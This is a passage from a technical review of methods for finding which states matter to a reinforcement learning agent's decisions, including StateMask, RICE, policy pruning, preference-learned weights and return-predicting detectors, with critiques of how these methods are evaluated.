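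Errors in the action values are a more serious problem. A robot that turns left 99 times in 100 has little data on what happens when it turns right. The range is especially sensitive to such errors because it depends only on the highest and lowest estimates. Suppose all actions in a state are equally good, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The range then averages about 1.1 with two actions and 2.1 with four. In Ms. Pac-Man, noise alone could make a crossing look more important than a corridor.

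Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to the number of actions and that poorly trained agents have less accurate values. They suggest this may be why participants showed a significant preference for HIGHLIGHTS clips only with the best agent.

The most worrying error occurs when the agent has never encountered a danger. If the delivery robot has never gone near the stairwell, it may give both turns similar values, and the summary will then omit the junction, the state a supervisor most needs to see. Huang and colleagues rely on people to notice such omissions, but in their Pong study a missing critical state did not significantly reduce trust. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help if at least one of them knows the danger. However, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that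 action values are hard to compare between agents. Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's values to run from 0 to 1 for this reason.

The best remedy for bad value estimates is to run the alternatives. Amitai and Amir's method, DISAGREEMENTS, follows one agent until a second agent would choose a different action, then runs each agent separately for a few steps. The importance of the disagreement is the difference between the values of the two states they reach. If one agent overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but both cars end up in the same position, its importance is 0, even if each agent gives the other's choice a low value. Participants identified the better of two agents more accurately with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS. The method still relies on the agents' value estimates for the final states, whereas F and colleagues force detours and measure the outcome itself.

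Measuring outcomes takes many runs when returns are noisy. If the return after each turn at the delivery robot's junction had a standard deviation of 5, it would take about 62 runs of each turn before the true difference of 1.8 was twice its standard error. The range takes almost no computation once the action values exist, so it is a sensible way to choose which states to test first. The tests should also include some randomly chosen states, because choosing by range alone would miss any danger that the action values don't reflect.

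## Learned masks that replace the agent's actions

Forcing a different action in one state at a time would take too many runs. Instead, a neural network can learn in which states an override does harm, using many runs with random overrides. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains such a network, called a mask, to replace some of a trained agent's actions with random ones while keeping the return the same. The states where the mask keeps the agent's own action count as important.

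### How StateMask trains the mask

At every step, the agent and the mask both receive the current state. The agent picks an action, and the mask outputs the probability of replacing it with a random one. The agent's policy stays fixed throughout. A state's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action there.

In Pong, for example, a few random moves rarely change the result while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, so a well-trained mask replaces the agent's actions during that time. It keeps the agent's actions when the ball is about to reach the agent's own paddle, when one random move can lose the point.

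Training the mask requires the agent's observations, actions and rewards, but not its action values or access to the inside of its policy network. It also requires a simulator, where random actions do no damage.

The objective is to minimise

|J(masked agent) − J(original agent)|

where J is the expected return. The absolute value matters for agents that make mistakes. A random action can be better than a bad one, so a masked agent could earn more than the original. It would then no longer behave like the agent that the mask is supposed to explain.

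Cheng and colleagues put a ceiling on the masked return in each update. Without one, raising the return whenever it is too low and lowering it whenever it is too high could make it swing around the original agent's return forever. Suppose the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent currently earns 7. Any new return between 7 and 13 is no further from 10 than before, so the update raises the masked return with a ceiling of 13. If the predicted return exceeds the ceiling, a penalty grows until it reverses the direction of the update. The updates use PPO.

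They prove that a strict version of this procedure never moves the masked return further from the original. The proof covers only updates that start below the original return. For example, a masked agent that starts above it with a return of 12 would need a new return of at least 12 and at most 8, which is impossible. The proof also limits how far the mask can change in any state, but the implementation uses PPO's looser limit. Still, the gap between the masked and original returns shrank during training in all ten games they tried.

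A mask that never replaces an action trivially solves the objective. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues add a bonus w for each unit of average replacement probability, but they set w to 0 in five of the ten games.

| Game | Bonus w | Change in average return under the mask |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0 | 0.00% |
| StarCraft II | 0 | 0.40% |
| Pong | 0.0001 | 0.89% |
| Connect 4 | 0.001 | 2.09% |
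| You-Shall-Not-Pass (a runner against a blocker) | 0 | 2.58% |
| Pendulum | 0 | 5.56% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.00001 | 6.43% |
| Kick-And-Defend (a penalty shoot-out) | 0 | 7.78% |
| Breakthrough (a board game) | 0.001 | 11.02% |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 0.001 | 14.98% |

These small changes are impressive only if the mask replaced many actions. Cheng and colleagues plot the share of replaced actions for Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a larger w led to more replacements and hardly affected the quality of the explanations. The perfect result in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, could come from a mask that replaced almost no actions.

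Without the bonus, training still lowers the replacement probability in states where random actions hurt performance, so the most important states can still rank highest. Where random actions make no difference, training doesn't push the probability up or down. A middling score may therefore mean only that training didn't change the probability for that state.

### Paying the mask to intervene

A year later, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplified the training. Four of the six authors also worked on StateMask. The new version drops the absolute value and the ceiling, and trains the mask with ordinary PPO on the reward

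R′ = R + α · m

where m is 1 if the mask replaces the action and 0 if it keeps it. The bonus α was between 0.0001 and 0.01. Training took 16.8% less time on average, and the explanations scored about as well as StateMask's.

Replacing an action is worthwhile if the expected loss is smaller than the bonus α. At the delivery robot's junction, a random turn is wrong half the time and the expected loss is 0.9, so the mask should keep the robot's action. If α is 0.01, the mask should also keep the action in a state where the expected loss is only 0.02. A mask trained to completion would therefore give both states an importance of 1, although the junction matters 45 times as much. Any ranking among important states comes from unfinished training or from a network that can't separate the states perfectly.

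The simplification assumes that the average advantage of a random action is not positive in any state. The difference in return between the masked and the original agent is a weighted sum over the states the masked agent visits, where each state contributes its replacement probability multiplied by the average advantage of a random action there. Under the assumption, the masked agent can't beat the original, so maximising its return is the same as minimising the gap between their returns.

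Cheng and colleagues call this assumption reasonable because a trained policy performs much better than a random one. But a policy can be better overall and still be worse than random in particular states. For example, if an agent always picks an action worth 0 when the only alternative is worth 1, choosing at random would be better, with an average value of 0.5, and the assumption fails. RICE is meant for agents that still make such mistakes.

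Cheng and colleagues had already found this problem in the StateMask experiments, when they tried a mask that simply maximised the return, with a bonus for replacements, on partly trained or otherwise weak agents. In Breakthrough, the masked agent's return differed from the original's by 28.57%, compared with 12.89% for StateMask. The difference was also larger than StateMask's in the other three games they tested, and the explanations scored poorly. The mask had replaced the agent's losing moves with random ones, so it marked the agent's mistakes as unimportant. RICE uses nearly the same objective, so its masks should be least reliable for these mistakes, which are the states a developer would most like to find.

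### The fidelity score

To test whether a mask finds the right states, Cheng and colleagues used a score from earlier work on EDGE, a method that fits a model to recorded returns. For each recorded episode, they took the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps by importance and found the longest unbroken run of steps among them. They replayed the episode up to the start of that run, forced random actions until its end, and then let the agent finish. The score is

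log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the episode. A higher score is better.

StateMask had the highest score in all ten games and at every percentage. The results are in bar charts, without exact values. StateMask beat EDGE by a wide margin in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes. It also came first in four more tests with weak agents.

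However, the score favours methods whose important steps are scattered. In an episode of 100 steps, a run of ten steps that changes the reward by half the maximum scores log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. A run of two steps that changes it by 0.3 of the maximum scores log(0.3/0.02) = 2.71, even though it has less effect. Value estimates tend to change smoothly from step to step, so methods based on them probably produce longer runs. RICE avoids this problem if every method gets the same window length, because it scores the fixed-length window with the highest average importance.

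The comparison with older methods is weaker than it looks. One baseline ranks states by their state value, which is a poor guide to which decisions are important. Cheng and colleagues attribute this baseline to HIGHLIGHTS and to the work on critical states and trust, but both compare action values. A second baseline uses the best action value minus the average, but several agents did not provide action values, so the researchers had to approximate them.

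The more fundamental problem is that the test uses the same random actions as the training. The mask learns where they change the reward, and the score measures the size of that change, so methods trained for something else are at a disadvantage. A high score is good evidence that training worked and that the result carries over to individual episodes, but it is not independent evidence that the marked states explain the policy. The score, like the range of action values, would be very high at the stairwell junction, even though the policy ignores what the robot sees there.

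A fairer test would use a different intervention from the one used in training. For example, a mask trained with random actions could be tested by repeating the agent's previous action or forcing its second choice. The test should also interrupt the agent during randomly chosen windows of the same length, to show how much any interruption would reduce the reward.

Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people to watch videos of Kick-And-Defend and choose which of four methods gave the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask won 71% of the votes for a strong agent and 59% for a weaker one. These votes measure how plausible the explanations are. The StarCraft II example is more informative because it is less obvious. The mask marked the early building decisions as important and the final attack as unimportant. By then the enemy army was gone, and the agent's units would destroy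 the remaining buildings without further orders.

### Retraining from the marked states

If a mask finds the states where an agent wins or loses, extra training there might improve the agent. In StateMask, Cheng and colleagues reset the game to the start of the most important run of steps and continued training from there. Strong agents' win rates rose only slightly, by 1.87 percentage points in Pong, 2.40 in Connect 4 and 0.47 in DouDizhu. Weak agents' win rates rose much more, by 13.60 points in Pong, 37.60 in Connect 4 and 69.00 in Breakthrough.

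StateMask's gains were larger than those of the other methods in every game, but often by a small margin. In Breakthrough, the three baselines gained 65.80, 68.40 and 68.80 points. An agent with that much to learn seems to benefit from practice starting at almost any state. The experiment did not include training from randomly chosen states, so it can't show how much the explanation contributed to the gains.

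RICE includes that control. Each training episode has a set probability of starting from the most important state of a recent run, and otherwise starts from the normal starting point. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table shows the average reward after retraining in six of the eight tasks.

| Task | Before | More PPO training | Marked states only | Mixed starts, random states | Mixed starts, marked states |
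|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |

In the four simulated-robot tasks, random states produced 86% to 94% of the improvement that marked states did, so most of the benefit came from further training. The choice of states mattered more in network defence and driving. Random states made the defence agent worse, while marked states improved it. In driving, random states produced only about a fifth of the gain from marked states.

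The "marked states only" column shows results for StateMask's retraining method, which made the agents worse in the last two tasks. Cheng and colleagues blame overfitting, since an agent that always starts in a few marked states gets too little practice elsewhere. In their tests, agents did best when a quarter or half of the episodes started from marked states.

They also give a theoretical argument for why marked states should help. The argument assumes that the mask's weight rises with an action's value, so that choosing states by weight is like following a better policy. This assumption does not always hold. In the delivery robot's corridor, driving forward has a high value, but the mask's weight should be low because the robot has no alternative.

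Better retraining is therefore indirect evidence of a state's importance. Cheng and colleagues note that the agent may already act perfectly in a critical state, so practising there would teach it little. Conversely, a state could be a good place to practise because it leads to unfamiliar parts of the environment whatever the agent does there. The driving result shows that the mask contains useful information, but not that it accurately describes what the policy depends on.

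### Masks for several agents

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends the approach to groups of agents. Each agent has its own mask and shares a list of states with the others, so that they don't all explore the same ones. Unlike StateMask, the method trains the policies and masks together. The policies therefore learn in the presence of the random actions, and the masks don't explain agents that existed beforehand.

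The stated goal is again to keep the masked return close to the original. But the main loss for the mask is the squared difference between its average output and a threshold of 0.5. This loss does not depend on the reward, and a mask that outputs 0.5 in every state minimises it. Any information about a state's importance must therefore come from additional terms, which the paper describes only briefly.

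Maliha and Hougen report a "fidelity" of 0.91 to 0.92 in Connect 4, Pong, DouDizhu and a driving task, compared with 0.78 for StateMask. However, they measure how similarly the agents behave under shared masks, and agents can behave identically even when the explanation is wrong for all of them. The values for all four baselines are also identical to two decimal places in Pong, DouDizhu and the driving task, which would be a surprising coincidence.

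Maliha and Hougen's perturbation test is closer to the fidelity score. In Pong, random actions in the states their method marked lowered the reward by 15.1%, compared with 12.4% for StateMask. They first explain that a larger drop means the method has found more important states, which would favour theirs. They then contradict this by describing their method as having the smallest drop and presenting that as robustness.

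The definition of a critical state also changes. In the main algorithm, agents share the states where the mask output is at or below the threshold, which are the ones with random actions, but the appendix defines critical states as those above it. Until these contradictions are resolved, the results add little to the evidence for masks. RICE's matching fidelity scores are more credible, but they come from largely the same team as StateMask.

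### Ranking decisions by pruning the policy

An earlier method, from *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020), replaces actions without training a second network. It borrows a technique that programmers use to locate bugs. The technique runs a program on many tests, records which lines of code run in each, and ranks the lines by how closely they are associated with failure.

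In their version, states replace the lines of code. The user chooses a default action, such as repeating the previous one, and a definition of success, such as earning at least a certain reward. Whenever the agent enters a new state, the method switches that state to the default action with a fixed probability, usually 0.2, and keeps the choice for the rest of the run. After 1,000 to 5,000 runs, it counts how often each state occurred in successful and failed runs, with separate counts for the policy's own action and the default.

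One of the four formulas they use to turn these counts into a score is called Tarantula. Applied to successes, it is

score = p / (p + f)

where p is the share of successful runs through the state that used the policy's own action, and f is the same share for failed runs. (Pouget and colleagues print the bug-finding version, with success and failure the other way round, which would put harmful decisions first.) Suppose 100 runs pass through a junction. The robot uses its own action in 80 of them and succeeds in 72, and it uses the default in 20 and succeeds in 4. Then p is 72/76 = 0.95, f is 8/24 = 0.33 and the score is 0.74. A state where the choice made no difference would score 0.5.

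The method randomly chooses which states get the default action, so the counts come from an experiment and not just from watching the agent. Each state must occur often enough, however, so Pouget and colleagues group similar states, for example by shrinking Atari images to 18 × 14 pixels.

They check the ranking with a pruned agent that follows the original policy only in the highest-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else. The table shows how much of the original policy this agent needs to recover 90% of the original performance.

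| Environment | States kept, by ranking | States kept, in random order | Steps using the policy, by ranking | The same, with random default actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 61% |
| MiniGrid (a small maze) | 49% | 99% | 76% | 72% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 96% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 95% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 71% |

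Pruning by the ranking clearly requires fewer states than pruning in a random order, but the saving in steps is often much smaller. In Space Invaders, the pruned agent drops 70% of the states but still follows the original policy 93% of the time, because it rarely visits the states it drops. In 13 of the 17 Atari games where pruning reached the 90% mark, the agent needed the original policy in more than 80% of steps. In six other games, the pruned agent never reached the 90% mark. In one of them, Boxing, 75% of the states it visited had not appeared during the ranking, so it kept taking default actions.

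These figures are also somewhat optimistic because, at each level of pruning, Pouget and colleagues report the best result from the four formulas. If a smaller set of states gave a better result, they report that one instead.

Even so, pruning is a better test than the fidelity score because it measures whether the top-ranked states are enough to preserve the agent's performance, and how many of them there are. The same test would work for StateMask with a fixed cut-off, and would show how much of the policy can be masked without losing performance.

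Pouget and colleagues also compared a good CartPole policy, which balanced the pole for 200 steps, with a poor one, which balanced it for 97. The two policies chose the same action in about 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states and in 64% of states overall. Both policies were mostly right in the states that mattered most, and the difference in skill came largely from lower-ranked states.

### Important compared with what?

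Each of these methods compares the policy's action with a replacement, so the result depends on the replacement. When Pouget and colleagues switched the default action from repeating the previous one to a random one, Pong needed the original policy in 96% of steps instead of 42%, while Phoenix needed it less often than before. The choice of default therefore affects how many of the agent's decisions appear to matter. The ranking still beat a random order, and Pouget and colleagues conclude that the choice does not affect their findings.

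The choice of default action can also change which states matter. In MiniGrid, repeating the previous action makes turns important and straight stretches unimportant, since an agent already walking straight will keep going. A random action would make straight stretches important too, because it could turn the agent off course. Pouget and colleagues give a similar example for CartPole. If the default were always to push right, states in which the pole leans left would seem more important than their mirror images, although the policy handles both equally well.

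How the random action is chosen also matters. In StateMask, Cheng and colleagues specify that it differs from the agent's own action. In a game with only two actions, such as CartPole, the replacement would therefore always be the opposite action. At the delivery robot's junction, this rule would make the loss from a replacement 1.8 instead of 0.9.

The right replacement action depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know where a robot could safely run on autopilot should use the autopilot's action, and someone worried about a faulty motor should use the movements the fault would cause. A uniformly random action is convenient when there is no specific alternative in mind, but few real agents have their actions replaced this way.

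### States that hide one another

Testing one state at a time can make important states look unimportant. Suppose a robot has to leave a corridor and can turn off at either of two junctions. Its policy is to turn at the first one it reaches, and a random action makes it turn half the time. If an experimenter randomises only the first junction, the robot still turns at the second, so it always succeeds. Randomising only the second has no effect because the robot has already turned. Randomising both lowers the success rate from 1 to 0.75, an effect that testing each junction separately would miss.

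A mask can randomise both junctions in the same run, but the importance scores it gives are still misleading. Suppose success is worth 1 and RICE's bonus is 0.01. Replacing the action at the first junction doesn't reduce success, so the mask does it and collects the bonus. A random action at the second junction would then fail half the time, so the mask keeps the robot's own action there. The first junction gets an importance near 0 and the second gets one near 1. But without the mask, the robot always turns at the first junction and never reaches the second, so the only junction in a recording of its normal behaviour would be marked as unimportant.

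The mask correctly identifies a decision that the robot can give up as long as it keeps the other one, but a low score doesn't prove that the decision never matters.

Pouget and colleagues' method does better here. With random default actions and a switching probability of 0.2, about 100 of 10,000 runs would fail, all with the default action at both junctions. The Tarantula formula would therefore give both junctions the maximum score of 1. This works only because the method sometimes switches both junctions in the same run. With ten redundant junctions, a failure would require ten switches and ten unlucky random actions, so it would almost never happen. Deliberately testing groups of states would solve the problem, but there would be many groups to test, since 100 states already form 4,950 pairs.

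The effects of randomising different states can also cancel out. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one state, so a random action there would raise its chance of winning by 0.2. In another state, a random action would lower that chance by 0.2. Randomising both could leave the return unchanged, and StateMask could then mark both as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. RICE's mask would keep the agent's action in the second state but replace the mistake in the first, because replacing it raises both the return and the bonus.

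## Weights learned from returns and human preferences

StateMask learns its weights by interfering with the agent. A network can also learn state weights from recordings alone, by predicting which of two recordings a person would prefer or how much reward the agent earned in a recording. These weights show which states helped the prediction, but not necessarily which ones the policy depends on, because a state can reveal how an episode will end without affecting the agent's actions.

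### A reward and a weight from the same comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare pairs of clips and choose the one with the better behaviour. A neural network learns a reward function that explains their choices, and an agent trains on that reward. Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, added a second network that gives each state a weight. They assume that only a few states in a long clip determine which clip people prefer, and want to use those states to explain the learned reward.

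An encoder network turns each state s into a list of numbers, e(s). The predicted return of a clip is

G = Σₛ w(s) · (θ · e(s))

where w(s) is the state's weight and θ is a reward vector, the same for every state, that turns the list into a score. The weight multiplied by the score is the state's learned reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, then gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

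P(A over B) = exp(G_A) / (exp(G_A) + exp(G_B))

If clip A has a predicted return of 2 and clip B has 1, the probability is 0.73.

Training fits the encoder, the weights and θ to the choices, with two added penalties. One grows with the absolute size of the weights, which pushes them towards 0 in states that don't help the prediction. The other grows with the squared difference between the weights of neighbouring states. It keeps those weights similar, because an event such as an enemy's approach lasts several steps.

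The weight and the score can compensate for each other, as β and V can in a recurrent value function, so the size of the weight is partly arbitrary. The loss as printed puts no limit on θ, so dividing every weight by ten and multiplying θ by ten would leave every prediction unchanged and make the penalties smaller. Zhang and Kashima report that at least half of the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 in all 17 of their datasets, and they take this to confirm that the penalty selects a few states. Small weights alone can't confirm that, because it depends on how much larger the highest weights are than the rest.

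Zhang and Kashima drew 5,000 pairs of 60-step clips per task and simulated the choices between them from the true rewards instead of asking people, so these weights reflect how the task awards reward, not how people judge behaviour. They learned the weights from other agents' recordings before training a policy on the learned reward, so the weights can influence that policy but can't describe it.

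### The highest weights in BeamRider

In the Atari game BeamRider, the agent flies a spacecraft and shoots at enemies. Zhang and Kashima took the state with the largest absolute weight from each of 60 clips, inspected these states by eye, and judged about 75% of them critical, for example because enemies were approaching or the agent had just fired at one. The rest showed either the ship in open space or a flickering screen.

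Nearly half of the 60 critical states, those with the highest weights, come too late to be decisions because they show a result or its after-effects. By Zhang and Kashima's percentages, 15 show the agent's ship already destroyed, nine show a destroyed enemy, and five show only the flicker that accompanies such destruction. They count the flicker as a failure and add that the weight should ideally peak when a missile hits the ship, not after a life is lost. They hid the game score during training so that the networks could not exploit it, but the flicker reveals some of the same information.

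### Removing the marked states from the training data

Zhang and Kashima also propose a quantitative test called a perturbation analysis. They take recordings of an expert, remove the 10% of state-action pairs with the highest weights, and train a new agent to imitate the rest. They repeat this with larger fractions removed, up to 40%. If the removed states were indispensable, the imitator should perform worse.

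The test used four simulated robots. Removing 40% of the data at random did not hurt performance for three of them and lowered it by about 10% for the fourth, Ant. Removing the highest-weighted states hurt all four, and for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper the drop was already large when 10% of the data was removed. A comparison test removed the states with the largest learned rewards instead. According to the text, this had little effect on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and lowered performance on Hopper only after 20% was removed. The figure caption gives the opposite result, that it was effective only on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

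The test changes the data used to train a new agent, rather than the values, observations or actions of a finished one. It can detect some real decisions. For example, an agent trained to imitate the delivery robot would have no example of the turn if all recordings of the junction were removed. But random removal is too easy a comparison. Suppose the recordings contain 100 landings of a hopping robot. Removing 10% of states at random leaves about 90 examples of each moment of the landing, whereas removing the 10% with the highest weights could remove all 100 if the weight varies smoothly and peaks there. Deleting any other stretch of the movement from every hop might do just as much damage, so the fair control is to remove equally large groups of similar states chosen at random.

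### Later weights for preferences

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used real human choices, which the researchers made themselves. Their network reads a whole clip and produces a reward and an importance weight for each step, and the weighted sum of the rewards predicts the choice. The paper shows two clips from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. The weight spikes when the robot turns towards the goal in the successful clip and when it flips over in the failed one.

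Agents trained on the learned reward scored 49 on average across the AntMaze tasks, compared with 20 for the standard preference model and 59 for the true reward. However, Kim and colleagues train the policy on the rewards without the weights, which only help shape the reward while the preference model is learning. The weights also depend on the entire clip, so a step's weight can reflect what happened after that step.

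A choice between clips gives information only about their total rewards. Four steps with rewards of 0, 0, 8 and 0 add up to the same total as four steps with rewards of 2 each, so comparing the clips can't distinguish the two patterns. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the standard model's rewards were almost constant within a clip. The Preference Transformer's rewards varied more but still differed substantially from the true rewards. Gao and colleagues add that weights learned only from choices between whole clips are difficult to interpret.

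Their solution is to compute the weights from a demonstration by an expert. Each step's weight depends on its distance d from the most similar step in the demonstration:

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ/τ)

A small temperature τ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. With one demonstration and 100 simulated choices, a robot arm learned to close a box in 46.8% of attempts, compared with 1.6% for the standard model. These weights are easy to interpret because they measure similarity to the expert. If the expert stands still while a door opens, waiting also gets a high weight.

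*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) takes its state weights from the attention weights of a network that predicts future states, on the assumption that people attend to similar states when they judge a clip. These weights are two steps removed from the policy because they describe a model of the environment, which is used in place of a model of the human.

More recent work questions whether rewards learned for single steps are reliable. *PRIMT* (2025) reports experiments in which some reward models capture preferences between whole trajectories but are poor at assigning rewards to individual states and actions. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch harms learning, and they update the policy with advantages for whole segments instead. If they are right, a model can predict preferences well even when its weights for single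 states are mostly wrong.

Good performance by the trained agent is not a reliable check either. Gao and colleagues avoided D4RL, a popular collection of recorded robot data, because earlier research showed that agents can earn high returns on it even with incorrect rewards. Zhang and Kashima's four robot tasks come from D4RL, as does AntMaze, although the choice of reward model clearly made a difference in AntMaze.

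### Learning which frames predict the return

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) starts from returns instead of preferences. Its method, the Deep State Identifier, needs only videos of an agent and the return of each episode, not the agent's actions. A predictor network estimates the return from the video. A detector network gives each frame a number m between 0 and 1. Multiplying the frame by m dims it, leaving it unchanged at m = 1 and black at m = 0.

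The detector's loss has three parts:

L = λₛ · error(marked frames) + λᵣ · Σ m − λᵥ · error(remaining frames)

The first part requires the predictor to predict the return correctly from the dimmed video. A detector could achieve this by marking everything, so the second part penalises the total of the mask. The third part inverts the mask and rewards the detector when the predictor fails on what remains. Suppose a video shows the agent picking up a key and later opening a locked door, and either event alone is enough to predict success. Marking only one would satisfy the first two parts, but the third requires the detector to mark both.

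In an experiment without the third part, the predictor was right 88% of the time from the marked frames and 89% from the rest, so the supposedly unimportant frames were just as informative. With all three parts, accuracy on the rest fell to 65%. A version with a recurrent network did better, with 98% accuracy from the marked frames and 56% from the rest. Guessing would give about 50%.

The printed formula is flawed because it rewards confidently wrong predictions. If the predictor mistook every success for a failure and every failure for a success, the remaining frames would still contain all the information needed to tell them apart. The pseudo-code in the appendix avoids this by pushing the prediction towards 50:50.

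The masks are also less compact than Liu and colleagues suggest. In the first version of the network, the mask total was 63.7 when the detector marked every frame, and all three parts together lowered it only to 57.4.

### The grid-world scores

Liu and colleagues tested the detector in a small maze with six rooms, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labelled a state critical if it came just before or after the agent opened a door or picked up the key. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of marked states that were critical with the share of critical states that it marked, was 80.3%.

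The 80% score is less impressive than it sounds. With only the first part of the loss, the detector marked every state as critical and still scored 69.0%, so 69% is the useful baseline for comparison.

The detector's average confidence in different situations is more informative.

| Situation | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary state before the agent has the key | 49.6 |
| Trying the locked door without the key | 50.8 |
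| Opening an unlocked door without the key | 67.1 |
| Picking up the key | 78.4 |
| Opening an unlocked door with the key | 80.7 |
| Opening the locked door | 87.6 |

Liu and colleagues point out that the detector distinguishes between opening a door with and without the key, which shows that its output depends on earlier events. One would also expect this ranking from a measure of how clearly a state indicates success. Confidence is highest when the agent opens the locked door, because the agent has almost reached the ball by then.

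A predictor could also do well without learning what causes success. The successful episodes appear to come from an optimal policy and the failures from one that explored at random, so the predictor could recognise which policy produced the video, for example by detecting aimless wandering.

Agreement with human labels is also limited evidence, since people may misjudge which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar problem with the written reasoning of language models. It measures a step's real importance by its advantage, and finds that critics reading the text struggle to identify the important steps in correct answers. The critics do well on incorrect answers, but this may be because the decisive step there is often the final answer, which is easy to spot.

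### Comparing policies and disturbing actions

The same method can show how two policies differ. Liu and colleagues trained the predictor to tell which of two policies had produced a video. Both policies reached the ball, but one always entered a wrong room after picking up the key. The detector gave the highest confidence to the states inside that room. This is a correct and useful description of how the behaviour differed, but the agent decided to enter the room earlier, at the door, so the states inside show only the result of that decision.

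Liu and colleagues tested whether the marked states affect the outcome by disturbing the agent's actions in the 30 highest-ranked states of Pong games. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate fell, compared with disturbing actions in 30 random states.

| Agent tested | Random states | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from the training videos | 54.9 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
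| New random seed | 63.3 | 30.7 | 85.5 |
| Different amount of training | 50.2 | 30.6 | 83.7 |
| Different network | 49.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 |

This is better evidence than StateMask's fidelity score, because the detector learned only from videos and the test used a different intervention. At least in Pong, the frames that predict the result are often the ones where the agent's action matters.

A detector trained on one policy did worse than random selection on every new agent, so it had learned something specific to the original policy's games. A detector trained on videos from ten policies worked on all the new agents. Liu and colleagues describe this version as policy-agnostic, which is an advantage for finding critical moments in Pong but a drawback for explaining a particular agent, because the detector probably marks moments when any player has to act.

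They also used the detector to help an agent learn the Atari game Seaquest, by varying how many steps of reward each update included. The average return rose from 1,987 to 4,147. Choosing the number of steps at random raised it to 3,250, so more than half of the gain did not require the detector.

### Predicting an outcome and determining an action

Suppose the delivery robot reads the sign at the junction and always takes the correct turn. The depot has a shutter that opens in 80 of 100 runs and sticks in the other 20. Once the robot is inside and the shutter has closed behind it, a green light comes on. From then on, the delivery succeeds whatever the robot does.

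| | At the junction | When the light is on |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of runs that contain this state | 80% | 100% |
| Effect of a false observation | The robot takes the wrong turn | None |
| Success rate after a forced wrong action | 0% | 100% |

A return predictor would rely on the light, or on other frames that show whether the shutter opened. The junction would not help it predict the return, because the robot makes the same correct turn there in successful and failed runs. The detector would therefore mark the light and miss the junction, where the robot makes its only decision in the episode. A preference model could have the same problem if people preferred clips that end with the light on.

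A state predicts an outcome if knowing the state changes the expected return. It determines an action if changing what the agent observes in that state changes what the agent does. The junction only determines an action, and the light only predicts an outcome. More recordings of the same policy would not help, because a decision that never varies can't be correlated with anything.

Limiting the predictor to frames up to the present would prevent it from using the light before it comes on. But the predicted success rate would then jump from 80% to 100% when the shutter opened, and the robot does not control the shutter either.

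*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates the same problem with an environment that has two branches. In one, the agent's last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, and in the other, a coin toss does. Both branches can end in a reward of 1, but the last action deserves credit only in the first. The paper's method checks whether actions deserve credit by replacing sets of them in a recorded run and simulating what would have happened, keeping the original chance events wherever the state and action still match the recording. This identifies actions that affected the reward, but not the observations that led the agent to choose them.

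### When a weight supports a claim about the policy

A weight learned from returns can support a claim about one policy's decisions if the recordings come from that policy and the marked state occurs before the outcome is settled. The agent's actions in that state must also vary for reasons unrelated to the rest of the episode, ideally because an experimenter randomises them. If different actions then lead to different returns, the outcome depends on the choice of action. Liu and colleagues test this kind of dependence directly with disturbances in Pong.

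To test whether the policy depends on what it observes in the marked state, an experimenter would need to alter the marked frames, measure how much the action probabilities change, and compare that with the effect of the same alteration in unmarked frames.

Weights learned from preferences need a different check, because they can affect the policy only through its training reward. For BeamRider, the experimenter could set the learned reward to 0 in the flickering frames and train several agents with and without this edit. If the agents trained with the edit differed from those trained without it no more than the latter differed from each other, the high weight on the flicker would be evidence about the reward model but not about the policy.

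## Changing what the agent observes

The most direct way to find out which observations a policy depends on is to alter them and see whether its actions change. Early methods altered single pixels or small patches of an image. Later methods alter meaningful features of the environment, such as an enemy's position, and some search for the smallest alteration that makes the agent act differently.

### Gradients and blurs

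The simplest measure of sensitivity is the gradient of the policy with respect to each input,

∂π(a|x)/∂xᵢ

where x is the observation, xᵢ is one part of it, such as the brightness of a pixel, and π(a|x) is the probability of action a. The gradient shows how fast that probability would change if xᵢ changed slightly. Many researchers use the gradient of the logits instead, which are the scores a network converts into probabilities in its last step.

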